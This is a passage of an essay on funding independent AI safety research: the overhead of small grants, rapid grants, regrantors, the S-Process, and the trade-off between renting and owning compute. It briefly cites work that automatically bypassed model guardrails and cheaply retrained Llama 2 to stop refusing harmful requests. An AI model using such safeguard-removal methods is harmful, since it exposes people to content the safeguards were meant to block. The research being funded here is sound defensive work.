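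Later in 2023 the managers published fictionalised versions of applications they had narrowly rejected for lack of money. One applicant wanted $25,000 to continue work on a chess-playing language model, including improvements to the software that prepared its data. Another wanted $50,000 for nine months of work on lie detectors for language models. A third wanted $130,000 for a year of alignment research, to cover compute and living costs in an expensive area.

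Another list from the Long-Term Future Fund mixed requests it had narrowly rejected with ones it had narrowly accepted. They included $65,000 for three people to spend three months building a test of whether language models pursue goals, and $60,000 for six months of research on deception. The smallest request was $6,000 from someone with a full-time job in industry who wanted to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable Python programs. A reader complained that the fund hadn't marked which requests it had accepted, which would have been the most useful thing to know.

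Nearly all of these applicants asked for money to cover their time, so the lists are a good guide to the LTFF's marginal stipend but contain very little information about its marginal compute grant.

Managers also fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for. But some applicants had better-paid alternatives, so even a 20% cut could make the grant unattractive. In the discussion below the *EA Funds organisational update*, Parikh also worried that applicants might accept a bad deal because they felt unable to refuse a funder. A volunteer organiser answered that getting 30% of a budget was much better than being rejected.

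### Why a $600 grant is expensive to assess

Some of the work of making a grant is much the same whatever the size of the grant. Someone has to read the application, check who the applicant is, agree terms, send the money and read the final report.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A funder accepts one application in three, and staff time costs $100 an hour. Staff spend one hour on each request for $600 of compute and 20 hours on each request for $500,000 from an organisation. Paperwork for a successful applicant takes two hours for the small grant and ten for the large one.

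| | $600 grant | $500,000 grant |
|---|---|---|
| Assessing three applications | 3 hours | 60 hours |
| Paperwork for the successful one | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| Total cost | $500 | $7,000 |
| Cost as a share of the grant | 83% | 1.4% |

The funder puts 20 times as much effort into reviewing each large application but spends only a sixtieth as much on review per dollar granted. To cut the review cost of the small grant to 1.4% of its value, staff would have to finish all the work, including rejecting other applications, in five minutes.

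EA Funds' actual running costs were fairly low, at about $700,000 a year for its four funds, mostly for grantmaking. Parikh put this at under 4% of the money the funds gave out. But 4% of the LTFF's average grant is about $1,400, more than twice the value of a $600 grant. The $700,000 also excludes some labour, because managers on Open Philanthropy's staff worked for the funds unpaid.

Funders who can't evaluate a proposal properly may reject it. Scott Alexander's general grants programme received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), some of the unfunded applications were great ideas that the evaluators couldn't examine in enough depth to feel comfortable supporting.

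For very small grants, funding every applicant can be better than choosing among them. Suppose 100 people ask for $600 each and 80 of them would use it well. Funding everyone costs $60,000, or $750 per good project. Spending an hour reading each application, at $100 an hour, costs $10,000. If the funder then rejects three-quarters of the bad applications and a tenth of the good ones, it funds 72 good projects and 5 bad ones. The total cost is $56,200, or $781 per good project, which is slightly worse than funding everyone.

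If only 60 of the 100 would use the money well, reading the applications brings the cost per good project down from $1,000 to about $900. If the grants are $60,000 each, reading saves much more money in both cases. So for a funder of tiny grants, the quality of the applicants matters more than careful selection among them. Most of the shortcuts funders use either attract better applicants or rely on the judgement of someone who already knows them.

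### Rapid grants

BlueDot Impact let participants in one of its courses, a project sprint, request $50–100 to run their first experiments. If the results were promising, they could apply again for up to $500. According to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Small Grants for the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, the form took most people under 15 minutes and an answer typically came within five working days. The grants covered compute, model access, hosting and paywalled papers, but not anyone's time, a laptop or, in most cases, a ChatGPT subscription. Participants spent their own money first and claimed it back, so BlueDot kept whatever they didn't use.

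Funders do much of their choosing through the two stages of funding. Nobody can tell from a short proposal whether a beginner will finish an experiment, but $100 is often enough to find out, which is about what an hour of a grantmaker's time costs.

Over a few months, BlueDot Impact made 77 of these grants, totalling a little over $50,000 and averaging about $650. Most of the money paid for compute and model access for people who were testing models, training small ones or repeating earlier safety research. The staff looked for work already in progress, a specific cost that was holding it up, and a reason to believe it mattered for AI safety. They thought some of their best grants had paid for other things, so they extended the programme to events and other projects and raised the limit to $10,000. For requests above $5,000, they might arrange a quick call.

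The limit has since doubled again, to $20,000, according to BlueDot Impact's *Rapid Grants*, which lists 1,362 grants totalling $4.3 million, or about $3,200 each. The form still takes about 15 minutes to complete, and decisions take about five days on average. Manifund's higher total for BlueDot, $9.15 million, presumably includes other programmes, such as BlueDot's grants for people changing careers.

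Manifund counted one full-time person at BlueDot. If that person made all 1,362 grants in an 1,800-hour year, each grant would take about 80 minutes, including the time spent on rejections. At $100 an hour, this comes to $130 per grant, or 4% of the average grant. BlueDot may well have more help, but even three times this cost would be low for grants of this size.

It is harder to say whether BlueDot still chooses well. It designed the process for people who wanted $100 and had a course facilitator who knew their work. The grants can now cover living costs, and one bad decision at the $20,000 limit wastes as much as 200 bad $100 grants for first experiments. By the arithmetic above, an application that large deserves much more than 80 minutes of review.

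### Regrantors and nominations

Another shortcut is to let someone who already knows the applicants choose the grants. A funder can give this person, called a *regrantor*, a budget and the power to make grants from it. A regrantor who has worked with a researcher for six months can decide in an afternoon, having already done most of the assessment. Manifund gives some people regranting budgets.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes what it calls speculation grants. Its *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source* describes about 20 volunteers, with budgets totaling roughly $10 million, who can fund urgent requests at any time of year. The fund later adjusts their budgets so that volunteers who choose well have more to give.

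*Lightcone Commons* describes a similar scheme on its own platform. Suppose a regrantor gives a project $10,000 immediately. If the next full funding round awards the project at least that much, the $10,000 returns to the regrantor's budget. If the round awards it nothing, the regrantor has $10,000 less for other projects, though the platform encourages funders to refund part of the money for near misses. This gives regrantors a good reason to avoid weak projects and lets researchers receive money without waiting for the round.

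The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round gives some idea of how quick funding decisions compare with slow ones. By the time the fund finished its full evaluation, speculation grantors had already paid out about $6.7 million to projects on the final list. Seven of those projects had received more than the evaluators recommended. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, had received $235,000, and the evaluators recommended $85,000. The excess across the seven projects came to $590,000, or about 9% of the $6.7 million.

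That figure is reassuringly low, but the real one is probably higher. The seven excesses on the list add up to $590,000, so the total seems to leave out any project that received a speculation grant and then no recommendation. The two judgements also weren't independent, because a project normally needed approval for a speculation grant before the evaluators were sure to consider it. Most of these grants were also far larger than $600.

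FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does AI safety research, considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong track record because it has too little capacity to evaluate open applications, according to its *Grantmaking* page. A $12 million grant from Open Philanthropy funds the programme. It is meant for independent researchers as well as academics, but all four grants on the page went to people at universities. Florian Tramer of ETH Zurich, for instance, is studying how attackers can corrupt a model's training data or steal the model.

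Nominations take FAR.AI very little work because the expert has already done the searching. But independent researchers are less likely than professors to have someone who could nominate them, which may be why none of the four grants went to an independent researcher.

### The S-Process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons both use a curve-based method called the *S-Process*, short for simulation process. It lets several funders share the cost of evaluation and allows evaluators to disagree. Evaluators draw curves for the projects, and a funder then draws similar curves for the evaluators. For example, a funder with $100,000 may trust one evaluator most for the first $60,000 and trust a second equally for the remaining $40,000. That $40,000 is split evenly between them, so $80,000 follows the first evaluator's priorities and $20,000 follows the second's.

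At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, software simulates where the money would go, and everyone can see the result before it is final. Evaluators then vote on which applications to discuss, argue about them and change their numbers. The funder can make adjustments at the end.

In 2025, twelve evaluators in three groups advised one funder, Jaan Tallinn. They recommended $34.3 million in funding, well above the expected $10–20 million, and they often disagreed. For example, PIBBSS, which supports research on intelligent behaviour in natural and artificial systems, received slightly over $1 million. One group had wanted to give it $1 million, the main group $12,000, and the third group nothing.

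Averaging scores, as the LTFF did, works against projects that divide evaluators. If one manager gives an application +5 and another gives it 0, the average is 2.5 and it fails at a bar of 2.9, while a project that gets a 3 from both managers passes. Under the S-Process, the enthusiast can fund the divisive project alone. That suits hits-based giving, because a project that turns out brilliantly may have looked foolish to most people at first. It also allows one overconfident evaluator to waste a lot of money.

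Lightcone Commons tells new evaluators to expect at least 40–50 hours of preparation and then 20–30 hours for each quarterly round. A screening team reads and tags every application, and evaluators get AI tools to help with the rest of the work. Evaluators don't have to read every application, and the platform no longer requires that each one get a full evaluation, so a $3,000 request from an unknown researcher could easily go through a whole round without any evaluator studying it.

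The platform's funding rounds are also too slow for anyone who needs a small sum, such as a few hundred dollars for compute. Applications for the first round closed on August 22, 2026, with results due around October 22. Someone who applied a day late could expect to wait five months for an answer, until around January 22, 2027, unless a regrantor stepped in.

### Paying an individual

Even after a funder approves a grant, paying an individual is harder than paying a charity, because someone has to make sure the money goes to charitable work.

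EA Funds did not process new grants in June and July 2025 while it reorganised. Requests that arrived after May 9 had to wait until at least August. When it resumed, it gave priority to registered charities in the United States and Britain. EA Funds' *Evaluation Process Update* said individuals could still apply but should allow extra time. It also said the funds usually made grants within 21 days.

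The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on fiscal sponsors. In 2025 it recommended $258,000 for the independent researcher John Wentworth, with Lightcone Infrastructure as the receiving charity. Several other small projects went through another sponsor, Ashgro. Lightcone Commons has a nonprofit for charitable grants and a company that signs contracts with other recipients. Its normal fee covers both.

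Reimbursement is simpler for very small grants because a receipt from a cloud company shows what the money bought. BlueDot now pays a lump sum instead and asks for a short report within 60 days of the work ending. It can't send money to 23 countries and territories, including China and India, which have a large share of the world's programmers.

These rules also influence which projects funders consider. Parikh found that the Centre for Effective Altruism's legal and practical limits came to shape what the fund was willing to look at. A good project that needed an unusual contract was at a disadvantage before anyone had judged the research.

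### Slow replies

Applicants complained most about the waiting. *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023), by departing chair Asya Bergal, gives a median response time of 29 days for January 2022 to April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's whole history. The mean was higher because a few people waited a very long time. Meanwhile, the fund still promised an answer within eight weeks on its application form.

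The fund had switched from three rounds a year to open applications, and applications rose from 211 in 2020 to 878 in the year to March 2023. The part-time managers generally worked 3–10 hours a week. Five managers working six hours a week would have had less than two hours per application. Usually only one manager looked at each application, with Bergal as a second reader, so the average score was often based on only one or two people's scores.

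Managers accepted much of the criticism but thought some of it was unfair. They pointed out that demand had grown about fivefold, that FTX's collapse had made every decision harder, and that other funders in the field didn't seem faster. A fundraiser who joined the discussion guessed that conventional foundations take three to six months.

That comparison is fair for a stipend that starts in the autumn but less helpful for compute. If $3,000 of compute saves a researcher four weeks, an eight-week wait for the money can cancel the benefit, unless the researcher has other useful work to do. Delays can also drive people away. The person who ran AI Safety Support, a group that helped people enter the field, wrote that their experience with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close it. Parikh apologised and asked for details.

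The Transformative AI Fund has a full-time team partly for this reason, but EA Funds has declined to promise a response time until it can meet one. *Transformative AI Fund* gives $10,000 as the low end of the usual range, so most requests for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars of compute will still have to go elsewhere.

### Insiders and outsiders

A former LTFF manager left for other reasons but decided not to return, partly because they were sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles, with little supervision. They wanted the fund to recruit more widely and to hire managers with more time, even if those managers had less expertise.

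Nearly all of these shortcuts favor applicants with connections. BlueDot says that members of its own community are more likely to get a grant. FAR.AI wants a nomination from an expert. Regrantors fund people they have heard of, and Habryka selects most of the evaluators on Lightcone Commons. Knowing the applicant keeps the cost of these decisions low, so a funder that gave strangers an equal chance would have to spend more on evaluating each grant or accept more mistakes.

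It seems reasonable for a funder to favour their own students when giving out $100 of compute, particularly if it is easy to become a student. This is harder to defend for a $20,000 grant, because that amount justifies spending a few hours on a stranger's application, and the field loses more if the stranger had the better idea.

Others object that the grantmakers have too little experience of grantmaking elsewhere. In 2025 the head of an advocacy group that several of these funders had turned down looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff at five of them, including the LTFF and Open Philanthropy, and found almost nobody who had made grants outside the effective altruism movement. The critic had spent five years helping to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges awarded points on a published scale, such as up to eight points for providing as many apartments as promised.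 AI safety funders, by contrast, mostly sent short rejections with no scores and few reasons.

One LTFF manager replied that no functioning fund had formal criteria, but the critic disproved this with several examples. A better reply was that the LTFF deliberately chose managers with different principles, and a single scale would have undermined that choice. Other grantmakers worried that applicants would learn to aim for high scores instead of doing good work. The Transformative AI Fund has at least brought in some outside experience. Loïc Watine, the director of EA Funds, previously led research and policy at Innovations for Poverty Action, which runs studies of anti-poverty programmes, and his teams there also worked on grantmaking.

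A points system would probably do harm in judging unusual research ideas, because the most valuable application may fit no category. Requests for compute are much more alike, so a funder can announce in advance that it will check whether the applicant has already run a smaller version and whether the budget matches the experiment. If writing this checklist took 40 hours and using it saved ten minutes per application, the funder would recover the time after 240 applications. BlueDot makes about that many grants every two months.

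## Paying for compute: credits, shared clusters and owned machines

To provide compute, a funder can send money, as BlueDot does with its small grants, and let the researcher rent a machine. It can also arrange credits with a company, offer time on a shared cluster (a group of connected machines that many people use) or buy the hardware. The choice affects the cost and determines who loses out when rents rise, machines stand idle or a provider changes its plans.

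### What academics have to work with

The best figures on compute scarcity come from universities. For *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Some with better access could use four for weeks, or 8 to 16 for days. Eighty-five per cent had no budget for cloud computing, so they depended on their university's hardware, which two-thirds rated 3 out of 5 or worse. One respondent reported waiting two to three days for a GPU.

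The survey had a small sample and spread through word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Access to compute also varied a lot. One professor's college had a single desktop computer with four gaming cards, while Swiss universities were soon to share 10,000 H100s. Independent researchers usually have no access to a university cluster.

The same team estimated how long this sort of hardware takes to *pre-train* a language model, or train it from scratch on a huge amount of text. They timed a few training steps on each machine and scaled the result up to a full run. The models belong to Pythia, a family of open models built for research.

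| Parameters | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A6000s | 4 A100s | 4 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 days | 7 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 410 million | 35 days | 26 days | 12 days | 6 days |
| 1 billion | 77 days | 40 days | 18 days | 8 days |
| 2.8 billion | 485 days | 150 days | 71 days | 31 days |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 days | 819 days | 170 days | 69 days |
| Price of the machine in 2024 | $13,000 | $27,000 | $84,000 | $128,000 |

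These times assume good software settings. With default settings, the billion-parameter model would take 41 days on four A100s instead of 18. To find the best settings, the team tried up to 22 combinations of memory-saving techniques, which took a few hours for each model and machine. On average, the best combination was 2.3 times as fast as the median one. A few hours of expert help can therefore speed up training more than doubling the number of chips would.

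Four A100s can pre-train a one-billion-parameter model within three weeks, but a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take them nearly six months. This makes many experiments on how pre-training data affects a model's safety impractical on that hardware. But most of the cheap experiments described earlier start from an already trained model and need much less compute. Sixty fine-tuning runs of 75 minutes each take 75 hours on one H100, so four H100s would finish them in less than a day.

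Memory is often the harder limit. Schreiber and Goldstein consistently found emergent misalignment from insecure code in two open-weight models, the smaller of which has 235 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, that model takes up about 470 gigabytes, while four 80-gigabyte cards hold only 320. A researcher with four such cards can compress the model, which may change its behaviour slightly, or use somebody else's larger machines.

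### Credits

Researchers with credits for a service like Tinker train models on the provider's machines, so they don't need enough memory of their own to hold the model. Thinking Machines, which runs Tinker, announced its grants of up to $50,000 in August 2026 and listed questions it would like people to study. The company asks whether a filter can find hazardous passages in training data without throwing away a lot of ordinary chemistry, and whether developers can build safeguards into an open model that survive retraining meant to remove them. It also asks how much harm a released model makes possible beyond what people could already do, and whether ordinary commercial fine-tuning could accidentally cause emergent misalignment.

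These are good questions, and the company welcomes others. It had just released two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, so much of this research would help it judge the risks of its own products. The grants are for safety research on open-weight models, so they don't cover testing a closed model or developing a mathematical theory.

$50,000 buys a lot of compute for one person. In mid-October 2026, the median advertised price of an H100 was $3.53 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, $50,000 rents one H100 for about 14,000 hours, or 19 months of continuous use.

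But a dollar of credit is usually worth less than a dollar of cash. An index of completed rentals stood at only $2.74 an hour, and at that price the same 14,000 hours would cost about $39,000. Some of the gap may be because the two measures cover different sets of providers, but a researcher with cash can at least shop around, and can also spend it on living costs.

Researchers can usually get access to commercial models only if the developer provides it or a funder pays the developer's prices. OpenAI's fellowship, for example, gives outside researchers compute for about five months, on topics within the company's priorities. Mercor's $5 million programme may suit research comparing several companies' models, but it pays only institutions. Neither would have been enough for the o3 experiment, which needed copies of the model from partway through training.

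The company bears most of the financial risk of a credit programme, since it has to pay for the machines whether or not the research succeeds. The credits cost it very little if the machines would otherwise be idle, but it loses sales if paying customers want them. Companies therefore have most reason to cut these programmes when compute is expensive and researchers need help most. A fixed sum in dollars also buys less if the company raises its prices, and a study can become impossible to finish if the company withdraws the model being studied.

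### The Center for AI Safety's cluster

In February 2023, the Center for AI Safety opened a cluster of 256 A100 GPUs that approved safety research projects could use for free. By November, about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and produced 32 papers, according to *AISN #28* (2023), the center's newsletter reviewing the year. The next review, *AISN #45* (2024), put the totals at around 350 researchers and 109 papers, which had been cited more than 4,000 times.

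Some of these papers were influential. One showed how to bypass the safety guardrails of GPT-4 and other models automatically. Another, co-authored by Owain Evans, found that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn that B is A. A third described retraining Meta's Llama 2, on a budget of a few hundred dollars, until it refused fewer than 1% of harmful requests. That work didn't need a cluster of 256 chips, and a small grant could have paid for it.

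The Center for AI Safety also lists a paper on detecting Android malware, which is useful but has little to do with the dangers of advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, co-wrote several papers on the list, so the total of 109 probably includes some of the Center's own research. The Center might have found machines for that work anyway.

In a survey of the cluster's users, 70% of the laboratories that replied said their project would not have been possible in its current scope without the cluster. The other 30% said it had sped up their research significantly. If accurate, these answers are strong evidence of counterfactual impact, but the respondents were describing a free service they presumably wanted to keep. Some of the 70% might also have been able to run a smaller version of the same study without the cluster.

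The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster Resources and Documentation* describes 32 machines with eight A100s each, hosted on Oracle's cloud. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated that one such machine costs about $650,000 to reserve on Amazon's cloud for five years, or less than $200,000 to buy. At those prices, the whole cluster would cost about $4.2 million a year to rent or up to $1.3 million a year to own, before electricity and staff. Over the 23 months to the end of 2024, that comes to $2.5 million to $8 million, or roughly $22,000 to $73,000 of compute per paper.

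Most of the experiments described earlier cost far less. If the chips ran all the time, each paper would have used about 39,000 chip-hours, 13 times as many as the haggling study. Some of the papers must have involved much larger experiments, and abandoned projects also used time. But some of the machines were probably idle for part of those two years, and the Center, or whoever funded it, paid for that idle time.

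The Center for AI Safety did not limit GPU-hours for full project users, so they bore very little financial risk and rising market prices did not affect them. But they had to accept the center's conditions. Each project needed approval, and the lead researcher could initially add four collaborators. Access lasted four or eight months, after which the team had to reapply. Jobs stopped after 48 hours unless staff agreed to a longer run, and the scheduling software gave lower priority to jobs that needed many GPUs. Before conference deadlines, it could be impossible to reserve GPUs.

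The Center also barred work that improves AI's general abilities, even if that work makes models safer as a side effect. A funder that sends cash would find such a rule much harder to enforce, because it doesn't see which jobs the researcher runs.

Independent researchers don't seem to have been the main beneficiaries of the Center for AI Safety's compute cluster. According to the Center's *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster*, anyone could apply, but the programme was mainly for professors because capacity was limited. People in training programmes and other early-career researchers could also get access, but usually only to a restricted part of the cluster. The Center's page names 16 of the experts it has supported, all professors at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and ETH Zurich. Their doctoral students probably did much of the work.

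That form is now closed. According to its page, the Center limits new outside access to people who already have an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, the research philanthropy of Eric and Wendy Schmidt. Researchers therefore have to win a competitive grant to qualify for free compute, which excludes most people who apply for small grants.

The main risk of planning research around a shared cluster is that the rules about who may use it can change completely, even if access stays free. A researcher with $3,000 in the bank could still spend it on compute elsewhere.

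### Public clusters

The US government also provides compute. Its National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computing and other AI resources. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that the NAIRR pilot supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for an operations centre that will work out how a permanent version should run. An older federal programme, ACCESS, offers small amounts of computing time through a quick application and larger amounts through full review, but its current funding ends in 2027.

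Nine hundred teams is far more than the Center for AI Safety could support, but they come from every field that uses AI, and some used the computing time for teaching. Public computing time also tends to go to people who already have good facilities. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive American universities made up 71% of the users of these national machines and used about three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer point out that applying takes time and administrative support, and well-funded universities have more of both.

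New York's state-backed cluster, Empire AI, is stricter about who can use it. Columbia University's *Empire AI* describes it as a resource for eligible lead researchers at a group of research institutions in the state. Members can add students and colleagues, but *Empire AI Cluster Information*, from the University at Buffalo's Center for Computational Research, rules out external collaborators. So an independent researcher can't use the cluster even by working with a professor who has access.

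For such a person, the best use of a small grant might be to pay for a university affiliation. If a university took them on as an unpaid visitor and let them use its machines, a few hundred dollars in fees and paperwork could get them thousands of dollars' worth of compute. But they would face the same queues that the survey respondents complained about.

### The case for owning machines

Foresight Institute thinks more people should own the machines they use. Its request for proposals on local compute, *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP*, argues that open models are now good enough for serious research but that outsiders lack hardware they control. Researchers who rent expose their data to the provider and have to accept any price increase. They could also lose access entirely if a cloud company or a government decides to give the chips to someone else. According to the institute's figures,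 five companies hold 71% of the world's AI compute.

The warning about prices looks right so far. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data published this autumn by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which show that renting an H100 cost about 35% more than in January, and renting an RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, cost 65% more. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives 54% and 73%, and adds that H100 rents first fell by about 23% early in the year. At the 35% increase, a researcher who received $3,000 in January and spent it in the autumn would have got about a quarter fewer H100 hours than by spending it immediately.

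Losing access is less of a worry for someone who needs a single card. On 14 November, one rental marketplace alone had 15 offers of the RTX PRO 6000. SMM's *H100 in the Yangtze River Delta breaks 87,000* reports that a customer in China offered up to 100,000 yuan a month for each eight-chip H100 server in September and still couldn't find any for a three-month rental, but that is a separate market and the customer wanted whole servers.

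Privacy matters a lot for some projects, such as the one on isolating knowledge of chemical and biological weapons inside language models. But most cheap safety experiments use public models and data, and the researchers intend to publish the results.

Foresight Institute's grants, typically $30,000 to $100,000, are for building things that others could copy. The institute would like a cluster that an ordinary person can set up at home, software to run it without expert knowledge, and a plan for selling spare computing time to help cover the cost. Grantees must make their work open source. The institute also gives eligible projects at its hubs a budget for using its private machines. The October deadline has passed, and review takes about three months, so applicants should hear around the end of January 2027.

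### Renting or buying

Whether renting or buying is cheaper depends mostly on how many hours the machine will run. The RTX PRO 6000 is a good example because individuals can buy it and it has enough memory for many open models. It cost $8,565 when it went on sale in April 2025. By August 2026 Nvidia was asking $16,000 (Nasir, 2026, *Nvidia doubles RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell's MSRP to a staggering $16,000*), although one retailer still had it for $13,998.

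Suppose the rest of the computer costs $2,000, which brings the total to $18,000. The card draws up to 600 watts, according to Engadget's *Why NVIDIA's most powerful GPU is so rarely sold to consumers*. If the other parts draw 200 watts and electricity costs 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the machine costs 16 cents an hour to run. Buying becomes cheaper than renting after

hours of use = (price of the machine − resale value) / (hourly rent − hourly electricity)

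The rents in the table come from overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*, which collects prices from two online marketplaces, and from *Cloud GPU Pricing*, the price list of Akamai, an established cloud company. Akamai rents out the server version of the card. The table includes no resale value for the machine at the end.

| Rent per hour | Hours to break even | At 40 hours a week | Running all the time |
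|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 (cheapest marketplace offer) | 21,400 | 10.3 years | 2.4 years |
| $1.46 (typical marketplace price) | 13,800 | 6.7 years | 1.6 years |
| $3.00 (Akamai) | 6,300 | 3.0 years | 0.7 years |

For most people with a small grant, renting is clearly better. A $3,000 compute grant pays for about 2,050 hours at the typical rental price, less than a sixth of the hours needed to justify buying. The machine costs $18,000, as much as six such grants. Buying is better for someone who runs experiments day and night for two years, as long as the card doesn't break.

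Doubling the price of electricity from 20 to 40 cents per kilowatt-hour raises the break-even point at the typical rent only from 13,800 hours to 15,800.

Labour matters far more. If the owner spends an hour a week on updates, repairs and backups that a rented machine wouldn't need, that costs $2,600 a year at $50 an hour, about the rate of a $100,000 salary. Someone who uses the card for 40 hours a week saves only about $2,700 a year in rent after paying for electricity, so almost nothing is left to pay off the machine. A machine that runs all the time still pays for itself in about two years.

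Sharing the machines among more people keeps them busier but can also require staff. A hub would spend $360,000 on 20 of these computers. Foresight Institute's *AI Node Manager (San Francisco)* (2026) advertised a salary of $110,000 to $145,000 for someone to run its hub there. That job is mostly about the space and the community, but if the machines needed a full-time person on a similar salary, they would take 3.6 years to pay for themselves running constantly. If they ran half the time, they would never pay for themselves, because the salary would be more than the rent they saved.

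Owning machines is often practical for universities because they have many users and their researchers don't usually pay for the building, power or technicians. One university in north-western China charges 1.2 yuan an hour for a gaming card that rents for 1.92 on a commercial platform, though subsidies may explain part of the gap, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. The same report gives a single quote of 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server that rents for up to 85,000 yuan a month. At that top rate, the purchase price equals 40 months' rent, excluding the cost of housing the server.

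Future prices could easily change the answer. The break-even point for the workstation card would fall to about 8,000 hours if rents rose by another 65%, or to 7,700 hours at today's rent if the owner could sell the card afterwards for $8,000. Someone who bought at launch could probably sell the card today for more than they paid. But a buyer in December 2026 is paying nearly twice the launch price, apparently in part because memory is scarce, and would lose a lot of money if the shortage ended. That is a strange risk for a single researcher to take with a research grant. A funder or a hub that supports many people is better placed to take it.

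### Compute inside AI companies

All of these options give outsiders only a tiny amount of compute compared with what the leading AI companies have. If most of the important experiments need frontier models, the compute those companies devote to safety might matter much more than anything a donor can buy.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) models how a single company divides its compute between making models more capable (50% at the start), making them safer (5%) and serving customers (45%). These starting shares are assumptions, but Gan cites a figure from Anthropic, which put safety at about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute, including what customers use, would be lower.

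In the model, half of what the company learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, because staff can learn a lot just by studying the models it already sells. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to it. With a safety share *s*, the rate of learning relative to the starting point is

½ + ½ × √(*s* / 5%)

Doubling the share to 10% therefore speeds up learning by about 20%, and adding one percentage point speeds it up by about 5%.

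Gan then considers what happens if a regulator makes the company take extra safety compute from customers and use more of it early on. Over an 18-month period of rapid progress, customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive. The probability of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to match another of that group's judgements, so these figures aren't forecasts. Someone who doubts that more safety research would help much has no reason to accept the results.

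Still, if a company had 500,000 chips (an invented number), moving 1% of them to safety would provide 5,000, about twenty times as many as the Center for AI Safety's whole cluster. A law or public campaign that achieved this would increase total safety compute more than every programme described here.

But a donor with $5,000 can't buy that percentage point. The donor could put the money towards a campaign for it, but that again raises the question of whether to fund research or politics. Outside compute may still be good value compared with other ways of supporting research directly, even though there is so little of it. If a similar square-root rule applied to individuals, a researcher who went from one GPU to four would speed up their learning by the same proportion as a company that raised its safety share from 5% to 20%. Renting three extra workstation cards costs about $3,200 a month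 at the typical marketplace rate. However, the researcher's gain would apply to a much smaller amount of work, and Gan's model doesn't include outside researchers.

Outsiders can also influence what companies do with their own machines. An outside group discovered emergent misalignment, and Thinking Machines is now offering compute to people who want to study it.

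## Paying for shared software tools

Once somebody has written a program that reads the activations inside a language model, a thousand other people can download it at almost no extra cost. By contrast, when a researcher runs an experiment on a rented GPU, nobody else can use that chip for those hours. Free software is close to what economists call a *public good*, which is something that nobody can be kept from using and that one person can use without leaving less for everyone else.

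Public goods tend to be underfunded because each user would rather somebody else paid. If a tool costs $30,000 and saves 500 research groups $600 each, it saves $300,000 in total. No single group has a reason to pay for it, but a donor who cares about the whole field does.

### When a tool is worth building

The net value of a tool over *T* years is roughly

*T* × *N* × *h* × *v* − (*B* + *T* × *M*)

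where *N* is the number of users, *h* is the hours each of them saves in a year, *v* is the value of an hour, *B* is the cost of building the tool and *M* is the cost of a year's upkeep.

Here is an example with invented numbers. A tool costs $30,000 to build and $20,000 a year to maintain, so three years cost $90,000. Each user saves 20 hours a year, worth $1,000 at $50 an hour.

| Users | Value over three years | Value per dollar spent |
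|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15,000 | 0.17 |
| 30 | $90,000 | 1.0 |
| 200 | $600,000 | 6.7 |

Adoption matters more than anything else in the formula, and it is hard to predict. A good engineer might halve the cost of building the tool, but the number of users could easily differ by a factor of 40.

Suppose one tool in five attracts 200 users and the others attract five each. A funder who pays for three years of every tool spends $90,000 on each and gets $132,000 of value on average, or about $1.50 per dollar spent. If the funder pays for one year at a time and drops the unpopular tools after the first, the average cost falls to $58,000, while the average value falls only to $124,000. The return is then about $2.10 per dollar. This assumes that a tool's popularity is clear within a year, which isn't always true.

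Maintaining a tool that is already popular looks even more cost-effective. If the tool has 200 users, $20,000 of maintenance protects up to $200,000 of value a year. Even if the tool would provide half that value without maintenance, the return is five to one.

Hours saved are only a rough measure of benefit. They leave out people who would never have attempted the research without the tool, and they overstate the benefit to people who would have switched to a free alternative.

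### Four tools and who paid for them

TransformerLens is a software library for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what algorithms a model has learned. It loads an open-weight model, records the activations at any point inside it, and lets the researcher remove or replace them while the model runs. Neel Nanda wrote it after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team to try independent research. Anthropic had an excellent internal tool for this work, but according to the TransformerLens project page, Nanda was very frustrated by the tools available outside the company.

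Open Philanthropy gave Nanda $70,000 for independent interpretability research, though its description of the grant doesn't mention TransformerLens. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave $50,000 to Bryce Meyer, a software engineer, to improve open interpretability tools. Meyer later took over TransformerLens, and in 2025 he asked on Manifund for $10,000 for two months of his own work and $3,000 for a contributor he was mentoring. If donors gave the full $30,000, he could manage the library for the rest of the year.

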